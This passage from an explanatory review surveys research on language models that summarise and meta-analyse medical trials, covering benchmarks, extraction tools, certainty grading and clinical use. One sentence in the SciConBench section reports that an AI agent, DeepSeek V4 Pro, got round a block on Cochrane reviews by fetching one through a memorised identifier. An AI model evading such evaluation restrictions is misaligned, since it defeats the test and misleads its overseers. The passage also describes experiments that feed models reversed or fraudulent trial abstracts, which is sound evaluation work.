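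Accuracy rose as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, then levelled off. Extra medical training usually lowered accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage, and DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1.

### When no single study gives the answer

Polzak and colleagues also measured how many of the studies behind each question would lead to the review's answer if read alone. DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer 92 per cent of the time when every study would lead to it, and 41 per cent of the time when no study would.

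The two heart failure trials would fall into the second group. Each trial alone suggests "no difference", but the pooled answer is "lower". A model that repeats what most of its sources report will get such questions wrong, so 41 per cent is more than vote counting would achieve.

However, the method accounts for part of the gap between 92 and 41 per cent, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study showed. When a question rested on one study, this was close to asking the model the same question twice. If it misread the study, it would both answer incorrectly and record the study as disagreeing with the review. The other models' accuracy also rose with agreement, which is better evidence of a link because those models had not judged the studies.

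Even on questions with a single source, where studies could not conflict, no model reached 60 per cent. One of these questions, which all 24 models got wrong, concerned a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly from its starting level in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 answered "lower". The reviewers had compared the improvement in the two groups directly and found no difference. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ, because the two changes may be almost the same size.

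Correct answers can also rest on weak reasoning. Seven studies had tested whether antibiotics before breast cancer surgery prevent infections, and the reviewers pooled the results and answered "lower". DeepSeek V3 was one of only two models to get this right. Its explanation listed some studies with a significant reduction and others without, and suggested that the effect might depend on the type of surgery, but it did not try to pool the results. Polzak and colleagues could not tell whether the model had found the answer by some kind of intuition or by luck.

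### The answer that models avoid

The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. Models with an overall accuracy above 40 per cent seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

A question about schools during the Covid-19 pandemic shows what gets lost. One trial compared ten days of isolation with continued attendance and daily testing for pupils and staff who had been in contact with an infected person. The question was whether the rate of PCR-confirmed infections, with or without symptoms, differed between the two policies. DeepSeek V3 had access to the full article.

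| | Review authors | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome considered | Any infection confirmed by PCR | Only infections with symptoms |
| Missing data | Considerable gaps in the PCR results for staff | Not mentioned |
| Confidence interval | Too wide to settle the question | 0.75 to 1.22, taken to show no difference |
| Answer | Uncertain effect | No difference |

The interval DeepSeek V3 quoted is compatible with an infection rate anywhere from 25 per cent lower to 22 per cent higher under daily testing. A head teacher who read "no difference" might conclude that the trial had shown the policies to be equally safe. The trial did report that daily testing was "non-inferior" to isolation, meaning not worse by more than a limit set in advance, but this applied to infections with symptoms. None of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer.

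DeepSeek V3 did identify uncertainty in a more obvious case. A trial in 87 newborn babies compared two ways of monitoring their feeding, and recorded two cases of a dangerous bowel disease in one group and none in the other. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to answer "uncertain effect", and its response cited the small numbers.

DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake. Three trials had compared a device that closes a hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes. None found a significant difference in its main analysis, and the correct answer was "no difference". DeepSeek V3 chose "uncertain effect" because one trial had found a benefit in secondary analyses based on the treatment patients actually received. Reviewers normally rely on the analysis that keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, since patients who switch treatments or drop out may differ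 from the rest. Sixteen of the 24 models answered correctly.

### Asking for grades of evidence

If models overlook weak evidence, an obvious remedy is to tell them to look for it. Polzak and colleagues tried an evidence-grading prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane author, assign each study a level of evidence from a table, and then answer the question from its own summaries.

Results improved for the five models that had done worst with the basic prompt but got worse for several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 per cent. Models still did much better on evidence the reviewers had graded as high-certainty than on low-certainty evidence.

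The prompt's design may explain some of this. Its table mainly ranks types of study, from reviews of randomised trials at the top to expert opinion at the bottom. Most studies in a Cochrane review of treatments are randomised trials, so the table does little to distinguish them. GRADE instead rates all the evidence on one outcome together. The final answer also depended on the model's own summaries, which may have left out important figures. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* suggests that the grades may also have been poor.

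Another, simpler explanation for the link between accuracy and certainty is that models rarely give the answer "uncertain effect", which reviewers tend to choose when the evidence is of very low certainty. The low scores on weak evidence and on uncertain effects therefore partly reflect the same errors.

### How far to trust the answer key

Each correct answer comes from a single team of review authors. Other experts might have read the same studies differently, so some of the disagreements may be defensible. Polzak and colleagues did not have a second team of reviewers answer the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the 62 per cent. They suggest using a consensus of several experts in future.

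The distinction between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" causes more trouble. The annotators used "no difference" whenever the reviewers had written either "no difference" or "no significant difference", although Cochrane's handbook warns against treating the two phrases as the same. The invented tablet had a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.28. The correct answer would be "uncertain effect" if the reviewers had called this effect uncertain, but "no difference" if they had written "no significant difference", and a model can't work out from the trials which phrase they chose.

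Rescoring the answers with the two options merged would show how much this matters. Merging them would not make every error acceptable, because in the school trial the reviewers had specific reasons for doubt and DeepSeek V3 addressed none of them.

In other ways the answer key is lenient. The annotators labelled both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower", so a model that ignored the reviewers' "may" was still marked correct. They also excluded findings in which the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it. MedEvidence therefore tests whether a model gets the direction of an effect right, with hardly any check on whether it conveys the reviewers' uncertainty.

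The models also had only abstracts for about two thirds of the studies. The annotators had dropped questions that the text could not answer, but an abstract may still leave out the flaws that made reviewers cautious. Where full articles were available, using them rather than abstracts alone raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy by 4.8 per cent. Several of the weakest models did better without the full text, probably because they could not handle its length.

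Memorisation could instead have raised the scores, since all the reviews had appeared by early 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found a pattern consistent with this, using another set of questions drawn from systematic reviews. GPT-4o-mini answered about half of them correctly when fewer than ten papers had cited the review, and nearly 80 per cent when more than a hundred had. GPT-5, a much more advanced model, beat it by only 2 to 6 per cent.

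### What the studies add, and what happens when they are false

*MedMeta*, the 2026 benchmark by Ha and colleagues, requires models to write a conclusion, which is scored out of 5, instead of choosing between five options. It covers 81 meta-analyses, which draw on 2,250 studies across 24 medical specialties. The models tested date from 2025.

All seven models did better with the studies' abstracts than with the title alone, by about 9 per cent for Gemini Flash 2.5 and 46 per cent for Gemma 27B. The human raters also scored the conclusions based on abstracts higher, by one point for Gemma.

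Supplying abstracts also removed most of the benefit of medical training. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma from memory but only 0.14 points higher with the abstracts, and the 0.14-point difference could be due to chance.

Even so, the best score was just 3.17, which Gemini Flash 2.5 got using search results from a collection of 25,000 abstracts, most of them irrelevant. It scored 3.16 when given exactly the right abstracts, so having to search for the studies did not lower its score.

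All seven models followed the reversed abstracts, which Ha and colleagues call a universal failure to reject false evidence. That is a harsh reading, because the prompt told the models to rely strictly on the text provided and add no outside knowledge, and the team had asked for reversed findings that were medically plausible. A careful human given the same abstracts and instructions might well have written the same conclusion.

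The experiment by Mo and colleagues is more worrying because its evidence, from trials of toasters and poisons, was absurd. Together, the two studies suggest that models of this generation offered little protection against fraudulent trials.

### Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

MedEvidence did not originally include Google's models, but Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, later ran three versions of Gemini 2.5 on the 216 questions that abstracts alone could answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest, got 65.7 per cent right, two questions fewer than the smaller and cheaper Flash and Flash Lite, which each got 66.7 per cent. These scores can't be compared directly with DeepSeek V3's 62.4 per cent, which covers all 284 questions, but they do not suggest a large improvement.

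The main experiment in the same paper tested whether a model's conclusion depends on how a patient words the question. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the trial abstracts behind Cochrane reviews to answer questions about treatments. Some pairs of questions differed only in slant, such as "Does caffeine work for asthma?" and "Does caffeine not work for asthma?" Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the direction of effect each answer implied.

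When a model answered the same positive question twice from the same abstracts, its two answers implied the same direction 76.2 per cent of the time, so nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed. When the questions had opposite slants, agreement fell to 72.0 per cent. The effect of the slant grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the point over several turns of conversation.

Some of that disagreement must come from the judge, whose verdicts nobody checked systematically. The models also ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, and several were small. But patients use chatbots at default settings too, and a person who asks once cannot know that asking again might give a different answer.

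*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* found that GPT-5 matched the experts on single papers and rarely made anything up. Shaib and colleagues had seen GPT-3 do better with one study than with many, and that difference remained three years later.

### Finding the evidence as well

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores, which come from a harder test. Models received a question from a Cochrane review, searched the web for studies and wrote a one-paragraph conclusion. The benchmark, SciConBench, has grown to 9,214 questions and gains new ones every month. The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, too late to be in the original models' training data.

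A program splits each conclusion into small facts, and a language model compares them with the review. Two measures come out of this:

precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

recall = share of the review authors' own facts that the conclusion covers

Suppose a model writes 20 facts, of which the review supports ten, contradicts two and does not mention the other eight. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it covers four of the eight facts in the authors' conclusions, its recall is 0.5, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.47.

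Because Cochrane reviews are online, a model with a search tool may simply find the answer. Jung and colleagues therefore ran a second version that blocked the reviews, pages that mentioned them and search results published later. Before the team closed a gap in the block, DeepSeek V4 Pro used a memorised identifier to fetch a review from another database.

| System | F1 without web access | F1 with web access | F1 with web access, reviews blocked |
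|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | | 0.411 |

The two "deep research" systems, OpenAI models built for long web searches, gained the most from being able to find the review. o3-deep-research lost a third of its score when the team blocked access to the review. For the first three models, searching for the underlying studies brought no clear benefit over answering from memory, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower when they searched.

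GPT-6.1 Sol is from a later generation than the others, so it is the best guide here to what current models can do. Its score of 0.411 is clearly better than 0.337, but none of the newest models that Jung and colleagues tested exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1 with the reviews blocked. The review authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the team submitted them as if a model had written them. The scoring program therefore gives correct answers high scores, but this test did not measure how well a second team of experts would do.

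F1 measures agreement with the review, so a score of 0.411 does not mean that 41 per cent of the conclusions were right. A true statement counts against a model if the review does not mention it, and a different conclusion may be justified if the model found different studies from the reviewers. The figures also cannot be compared with those from MedEvidence, where the models were given the studies and chose an answer from a list.

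In the main test, between 44.8 and 84.0 per cent of conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that the review contradicted. Common failures included reversing the effect of a treatment and misdescribing the quality of the evidence. The team also read 20 logs of the systems at work. They found errors in drawing the conclusion in 18 of them, such as overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" or inventing an effect size, but errors in finding or choosing sources in only six.

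The percentages of conclusions with at least one contradiction may be too high, because the judging model has many chances to make a mistake in a long conclusion. If it wrongly marked a hypothetical 3 per cent of facts as contradicted, it would have a 46 per cent chance of flagging a flawless conclusion with 20 facts. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time, and the judging model agreed with them about as often.

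Jung and colleagues also tested three products that the public or doctors already use, without blocking the reviews.

| Product | F1 | Conclusions with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 50.8% |

OpenEvidence, which is made for clinicians, did best, but it covered only about half of the facts in the review authors' conclusions. All three systems could have found the Cochrane review online, so either their search failed or they misreported a conclusion that experts had already written.

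## What makes the reported findings more accurate?

Jung and colleagues read the logs of systems that had searched for evidence and written conclusions. Errors in drawing the conclusion were three times as common as errors in finding or choosing sources, so better searching will not prevent most wrong findings. Researchers have tried changing what the summariser reads, filtering what it writes, and using ordinary software for the statistics. Some have also built tools that help readers check a summary against the trials.

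### Marking the findings and sorting the trials

Only a sentence or two of an abstract states the result, and a fine-tuned summariser has to learn from its training examples which sentences those are. Wallace and colleagues made this easier by using one program to tag the sentences that seemed to give the main finding and another to tag the patients, treatments and outcomes. In an abstract on colistin, an inhaled antibiotic for cystic fibrosis, the tags enclosed the statement that it "was superior to placebo treatment". The researchers trained and tested BART on tagged abstracts.

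The tags raised the hired doctor's average rating for factual accuracy from 2.92 to 3.46 out of 5. Marshall rated 20 of the reviews and also scored the tagged version higher (3.70 against 3.35), but with so few reviews the difference could be due to chance.

Placing large, sound trials first in BART's limited input raised the average rating to 3.33, but combining this sorting with tagging the findings brought no further gain. Sorting may have filled the input with a few complete abstracts, leaving fewer tagged findings to draw on, but nobody has tested this explanation.

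Both methods take little human effort, because programs do the tagging and sorting. Sorting is much less useful now that models can take in dozens of abstracts at once. Tagging could still help, but it emphasises the sentences in which trial authors interpret their own results, where spin is common. The prompts that made models look for spin before rating a treatment might offset this. Neither method can help with the two heart failure trials, because their benefit appears only when their results are pooled.

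### Choosing among several drafts

A summariser that writes a wrong conclusion may also be able to write the right one. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung and colleagues tried to make use of this:

1. The summariser writes five drafts. For the trained models, the search for likely wording includes a penalty for resembling the other drafts. GPT-4 simply answered five times, with some randomness.
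2. The RobotReviewer classifier labels each trial "significant" or "not significant", and the majority label becomes the expected finding.
3. The same classifier labels each draft.
4. The program outputs the most probable draft that matches the expected finding. If no draft matches, it abstains, meaning that it outputs nothing.

The table shows the results for GPT-4 and three trained models. Flan-T5-Base is a small general-purpose text model, and AceSum is a system for summarising opinions. The scores with the filter cover only the reviews for which the program produced a summary.

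| Summariser | Macro-F1 without filter | Macro-F1 with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 45.0% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.538 | 0.660 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 35.8% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.633 | 71.4% | 67.6% | 35.5% |
| AceSum | 0.532 | 0.562 | 55.0% | 57.3% | 8.8% |

The filter raised macro-F1 for every summariser, but it left many reviews without a conclusion. Without the filter, GPT-4's conclusion matched the meta-analysis in about 64 of every 100 reviews and missed in 36. With it, about 35 matched, 20 missed and 45 reviews got no conclusion. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the withheld conclusions are wrong more often than the rest. The share of errors among the published conclusions stayed at about 36%, so by this measure the filter did no better than withholding 45 conclusions at random.

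### When the filter enforces a wrong answer

The filter determines the expected finding by vote counting. Neither trial of the heart failure tablet was significant on its own, so the expected finding is no significant difference. Suppose GPT-4 writes four drafts saying that the tablet reduces hospital admissions and one saying that it makes no significant difference. The filter discards the four correct drafts and outputs the wrong one. If all five drafts are correct, it abstains.

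The vote matched the meta-analysis in at most 61 per cent of reviews, fewer than the 68.6 per cent that always expecting "not significant" would have matched. This upper limit follows from the published scores, because every summary that passes the filter has the same label as the vote. AceSum's summaries passed for 91 per cent of reviews, and 57.3 per cent of them matched the meta-analysis, so the vote was right equally often on those reviews. The limit assumes that the vote was right for all the remaining reviews. Some of the vote's errors probably come from the classifier, which also misreads individual trials.

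DeYoung and colleagues also ran the filter with the true result of the meta-analysis as the expected finding, to test how often a suitable draft existed. In 41 per cent of reviews, none of GPT-4's five drafts had the right label, compared with 22 per cent for Pegasus. GPT-4's drafts were evidently too alike for any filter to help much.

Even with a better target, the filter would miss inversions because, like findings-JSD, it has only two labels. It also cannot require hedges such as "probably". In the team's parallel test on film reviews, the target was a sentiment score instead of a yes or no. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones had been filtered, and significantly preferred the filtered ones. The team did not run this comparison for the medical reviews.

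### Taking the arithmetic away from the model

A program that can obtain the pooled result can use it to write the conclusion, and has less need to choose among drafts. A meta-analysis needs only a few numbers from each trial. For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a hospital admission, these are the number of events and the number of patients in each group. For a measured outcome, such as blood pressure, they are each group's mean, standard deviation and size.

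In *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models*, Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues (2024) had models find the numerical results in trial reports and left the calculations to statistical software. The models of the time were poor at arithmetic, and people can check extracted numbers against the report more easily than they can check a finished conclusion.

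GPT-4 did best of the models tested on 110 trials. It got all four numbers right for 65.5 per cent of the yes-or-no outcomes and all six for 48.7 per cent of the continuous ones. It often took a number from the wrong comparison, outcome or time point. The models also missed simple inferences. If a report says that researchers randomly assigned 40 people to two groups, most readers will assume 20 in each, but the models sometimes answered "unknown" or gave an unrelated number.

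Newer systems do much better. *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract the data for 32 forest plots, the charts that show each trial's estimate next to the pooled one. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own system with four others on 195 trial results from ten reviews. The four others were Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI, which are general-purpose agents that can run code, and Manalyzer and meta-pipe, which were built for meta-analysis.

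| System | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes-or-no outcomes | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | Measured outcomes | 48.7% |
| AutoForest, without human edits | 32 Cochrane forest plots | About 83% |
| MetaRigor | 195 results from ten reviews | 87.2% |
| Codex CLI | The same 195 | 84.6% |
| OpenHands CLI | The same 195 | 71.8% |
| meta-pipe | The same 195 | 40.5% |
| Manalyzer | The same 195 | 32.3% |

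The first three rows come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of progress. MetaRigor got just five more results right than Codex CLI, so a specialised design may matter less than the underlying model. Manalyzer delivered only 64 complete results, 63 of them correct. Being this selective can make a meta-analysis less accurate, because leaving out trials can change the pooled estimate as much as misreading them.

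Extraction works best when the model knows exactly which result to look for. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) gave two models the harder task of listing the statistical associations reported in papers from five fields, with the variables, their roles, the statistical method and the effect size for each association. The models did moderately well on single items such as the country or sample size, but almost never produced a complete, correct record. They swapped the roles of variables, attached numbers to the wrong analysis and merged separate results. They did worse on longer inputs containing several papers. The papers mostly reported correlations and regressions, so the near-zero score for complete records does not apply directly to trials, but the same kinds of error occur when models extract trial results.

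### What a wrong number does to the pooled result

If a system extracts each result correctly 87 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a one in four chance of getting all ten trials in a review right, but many errors hardly affect the pooled estimate.

Yun and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat a Cochrane meta-analysis of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and deaths from Covid-19. GPT-4 made mistakes in two of the four trials and invented figures for one of them. The pooled odds ratio was still 0.92, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.07, almost the same as Cochrane's. The trial with invented figures carried only about 1 per cent of the weight, while the largest trial carried 78 per cent. The example shows that the method can work, but similar errors would probably distort the result more in a review of ten equally small trials.

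Other errors change the conclusion. Suppose a program swaps the treatment and placebo groups in the second tablet trial. Its log risk ratio changes from -0.25 to 0.25, and the two trials cancel out. The pooled risk ratio becomes 1.00, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.23, so the analysis no longer shows a benefit even though the software calculated correctly.

Xie and colleagues traced a less obvious error through a review of thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot, after large strokes. The review needed deaths within 90 days. For one trial, OpenHands CLI used deaths in hospital instead:

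| Outcome | Thrombectomy | Medical treatment alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 90 days (correct) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 | 0.93 |
| Deaths in hospital (extracted) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 | 0.93 |

Both sets of numbers are genuine and the risk ratio happens to be the same, so a check on significance or direction would miss the error. But a doctor reading the report would think that 24 per cent of the treated patients died within 90 days, when the true figure was 38 per cent. In another trial in the same review, meta-pipe reported 58 patients with a very poor outcome instead of 36, and the error carried through to both the statistics and the finished text.

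### AutoSynthesis and the limits of a close estimate

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a whole meta-analysis, from the search to the report. Language-model agents find studies, select them and extract their statistics. Another agent checks each number against the source paper and deletes any it cannot find. Ordinary code then calculates the pooled effect. A complete run with GPT-5.4 mini took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

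The detailed test used a question from outside medicine, whether language models write more persuasive messages than humans do. The team compared the result with a published meta-analysis. Both measured the effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations.

| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect estimates | 12 | 20 |
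| Pooled effect (Hedges' g) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | -0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| p | 0.53 | Below 0.001 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that other researchers have used when reanalysing studies. But the automated result supports the conclusion that language models are more persuasive, when the human result doesn't support any claim of a difference. Any estimate between -0.18 and 0.22 would count as agreeing with the human one, even though that range includes effects in opposite directions. The tolerance may be reasonable for judging whether two effects are similar in size, but it is far too wide for judging whether a written conclusion is right.

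AutoSynthesis's result is not necessarily the wrong one. It included a study published after the human team's search ended, but it missed two of the team's seven studies and included one that the lead author of the human meta-analysis judged irrelevant. The two analyses' values for the seven effect sizes they shared were only moderately correlated (r = 0.69), so the choice of studies may not explain the whole difference. Moving the arithmetic into code guarantees only that the numbers the models supply are averaged correctly.

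### From the number to the sentence

A language model can also make errors when it puts the pooled result into words. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes an open-source system in which Claude models extract the data, the statistical software R pools them, and the manuscript takes its estimates directly from R's output files. This should prevent the model from inventing or miscopying an estimate. A person must also make decisions at five points, including how to grade the evidence and how to interpret it clinically.

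A correct number can still appear in a false sentence. "Remdesivir reduces deaths (odds ratio 0.92)" has the right estimate, but the interval includes 1. Meta-pipe therefore scans the finished text for 12 patterns of overclaiming. These six are the closest to the errors that summarisers make:

| Pattern | Example of text to flag |
|---|---|
| Claim beyond the patients studied | "All patients with cancer should", when the study covered one type of breast cancer |
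| Confident wording for an uncertain result | "This clearly demonstrates", when the interval is wide |
| No evidence of an effect presented as evidence of no effect | "No difference in mortality was found", from two trials with 200 patients |
| Statistical significance presented as importance | "Highly significant", implying a large effect |
| Disagreement between trials ignored | "Treatment consistently improves", when the results vary widely |
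| Long-term claim from short-term data | "Long-term survival benefit", from 12 months of data |

The other six cover causal claims based on non-randomised studies, recommendations without a grade of evidence, unsupported superlatives, claims about outcomes nobody measured, understated harms, and claims of superiority over treatments the studies did not include.

The list is a sensible guide for an editor, but Lin and Yeh state that they have not evaluated its precision or recall as an automatic check, so nobody knows how many overclaims it misses or how many of its warnings are false. A program can easily find "clearly" or "definitely", but recognising most of the patterns requires knowing what the trials measured and how wide the interval was. None of the 12 patterns covers an inversion or a missed effect. For example, a program could detect an inversion in "The tablet raises hospital admissions"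 only by comparing the sentence with the pooled estimate.

Lin and Yeh present no validation data for the rest of meta-pipe either, but Xie and colleagues compared it with their own system, MetaRigor, on seven reviews, starting from data extraction. Meta-pipe correctly reported 38 per cent of the facts in a reference set, and 66 per cent of the facts it stated were correct. MetaRigor's figures were 72 and 83 per cent. Xie and colleagues also designed the test, which may have favoured their approach, but the gap is large.

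A safer design would use code to choose the key words as well as the numbers. For the tablet and hospital admissions, a simple rule could select "reduces" from the pooled estimate and its interval, and "probably" from the moderate grade. A language model would then only fit those words into a readable sentence. In meta-pipe and AutoSynthesis, the model still writes the prose that interprets the result.

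### Grading the certainty

The rule for choosing "probably" requires a grade for the evidence, and the meta-analysis provides only part of the information needed to assign one. Software can rate imprecision from the confidence interval, but a person has to judge whether the trials were sound and whether their patients resemble those in the question. Telling a model to grade the evidence does not work well. The evidence-grading prompt that Polzak and colleagues tried made DeepSeek V3 less accurate.

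MetaRigor divides the work more carefully. A language model judges risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias, and a program applies fixed rules for imprecision. Each judgement allows a certain number of downgrades. The program then sets limits on the total:

- The minimum is the largest single downgrade that any one judgement requires.
- The maximum is the sum of all the downgrades allowed, up to three.

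Suppose the model finds a serious risk of bias in the tablet trials, which requires one downgrade, and the program rates imprecision as borderline, which allows zero or one. If there are no other problems, the model must choose between one and two downgrades in total, and it should not count the same problem twice. Randomised trials start at high certainty, so one downgrade makes the certainty moderate and the conclusion should use "probably", while two make it low and the conclusion should use "may".

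In a test on 100 analyses, MetaRigor agreed with the reference on 80.2 per cent of the individual judgements but got the total number of downgrades right in only 55 analyses. When Xie and colleagues had the language model, instead of a program, apply the fixed rules, agreement fell to 68.8 per cent and the number of correct totals fell to 46. The rules mattered even more for overall risk of bias, where MetaRigor recognised nine of 13 high-risk results with the rules and two without them.

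These are the best figures here for automated grading, but nearly half the conclusions could still have the wrong word for certainty. The test also supplied information that the system would otherwise have had to extract itself, so extraction errors could lower the score further.

### Helping readers check the summary

The remaining option is to accept that a summary may be wrong and make it easier to check. *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) presents TrialsSummarizer, a prototype that retrieves five trials on a topic and links each word of its summary to the text that most influenced it.

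One program first sorts passages from the trials into patients, treatments, outcomes and main findings. The summariser processes each category separately, so each one gives its own probabilities for the next word. The final probability of a word is a weighted average:

p(word) = Σₖ zₖ × pₖ(word)

Here pₖ is the probability from category k and zₖ is the weight the model gives that category at this point in the sentence. Suppose the findings have a weight of 0.8 and the probability of "effective" based on them is 0.6. They contribute 0.48 to the total. The other categories contribute much less because their combined weight is 0.2 and their probabilities for that word are low. So when a reader clicks on "effective", the interface shows the main findings of the trials.

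This link shows which passages influenced the word, but those passages may not support it. In one example, the summary wrongly called chloroquine effective against Covid-19. A reader who spots such an error can choose a template that states the correct finding, and the model fills in the patients, treatment and outcome. This gives the reader direct control over the finding, but the built-in templates cover only an effect or no effect, not insufficient evidence. Ramprasad and colleagues did not test the interface with users. Their examples came from Marshall, who is also a co-author of this study, and they warn that the summaries are not reliable enough for medical use.

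Later systems link numbers instead of words to the source. MetaRigor rejects an extracted result unless every number in it has a valid link. Before this check, 35 of the 209 complete results were wrong. The check removed six of these, along with four correct results. The other 29 wrong results all had valid links, because a number can come from a real passage and still belong to the wrong time point or group of patients. Readers can use the link to find the passage, but they still have to compare it with the question.

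There is little evidence on how well people check extracted data. Pronesti and colleagues had four clinical experts and four graduate students prepare forest plots by hand and with AutoForest, which displays the original paper and an explanation of each extracted number. The participants rated the explanations' usefulness for checking the data at an average of 4.25 out of 5.

| | Students | Experts |
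|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by hand | 36.9% | 45.8% |
| AutoForest without edits | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| AutoForest with edits | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Share of values edited | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Time by hand | 53.8 minutes | 70.4 minutes |
| Time with AutoForest | 26.5 minutes | 29.8 minutes |

The experts' edits removed a little under half of the errors in the extracted data, and the students' edits removed about a fifth. The study had asked everyone to correct wrong values, so doctors reading a summary between appointments would probably check less.

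The study cannot show whether the explanations themselves helped, because nobody used AutoForest without them. It had only eight participants, and their accuracy when extracting data by hand was suspiciously low. By comparison, two researchers who independently extracted the reference data for MetaRigor agreed on 97 per cent of the results before any discussion. AutoForest clearly saved time, but its advantage over careful human extraction is probably smaller than the study suggests.

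### Matching the remedy to the error

Most of these studies report a single accuracy score, so we have to infer each remedy's effect on the reporting of significance, direction and certainty mainly from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Significance | Direction | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking findings and sorting trials | May help, but cannot pool results | May help | Little help |
| Choosing among drafts | Only if the expected finding is right | No help with two labels | No help |
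| Extracting numbers and pooling them in code | Strong help if the numbers are right | Strong help if the groups are the right way round | Measures imprecision only |
| Scanning for overclaims | May catch some errors, untested | No help | May catch some errors, untested |
| Grading with fixed rules | No direct help | No direct help | Right overall grade in 55 of 100 cases |
| Links to sources | Help a reader check single trials | Help a reader spot swapped groups | Little help |

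Computing the meta-analysis is probably the best way to correct errors in both significance and direction, because it replaces the model's generated conclusion with the calculation that reviewers use. Any errors are then likely to be in the data extracted from each trial, where people can find them. A reviewer with limited time should start with the largest trials and check the outcome, the time point and which group received the treatment.

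Links to the source can help a reader check the number of deaths in a trial, but not the certainty of the combined evidence, because no passage in a trial report states how far to trust all the trials together. Until automated grading of certainty improves, a person who has read the trials should choose between "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce".

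## When can an automated summary of evidence be trusted?

Most readers of an automated summary can't check it against the trials as a review author can, because they haven't read the trials and need an answer quickly. Whether they can trust it depends on how often the system makes serious errors and whether someone catches them before anyone acts on them.

### Who uses automated summaries

The best usage figures are for American clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* study of 950,000 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians sent 270 million queries over that period.

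A French-language commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), gives more detail from the same study. A third of the queries were about treatment and 14 per cent were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where it is hardest for the doctor to notice that a summary has left out a "probably". Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

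Review teams use a different set of tools, mostly to find studies, select them and extract their data. Gartlehner reports in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that Cochrane received 48 submissions when it invited developers to put tools forward for a trial. Elicit made the shortlist of nine, but Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The number of submissions shows how many tools are available but doesn't measure how many teams rely on them.

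Official bodies also have to deal with evidence that AI helped to produce. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has a position statement on such evidence. One of its aims, as quoted in a King's College London library guide, is to help NICE's committee members understand and criticise the AI methods behind the evidence they assess. NICE evidently expects to receive this kind of evidence, but expecting it is different from relying on an automated summary to reach a decision.

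### What the tests of OpenEvidence measured

Most of OpenEvidence's impressive test results do not measure whether it reports findings correctly. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model was the first to score 100 per cent on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Answering these questions does not require a model to convey how certain the evidence is.

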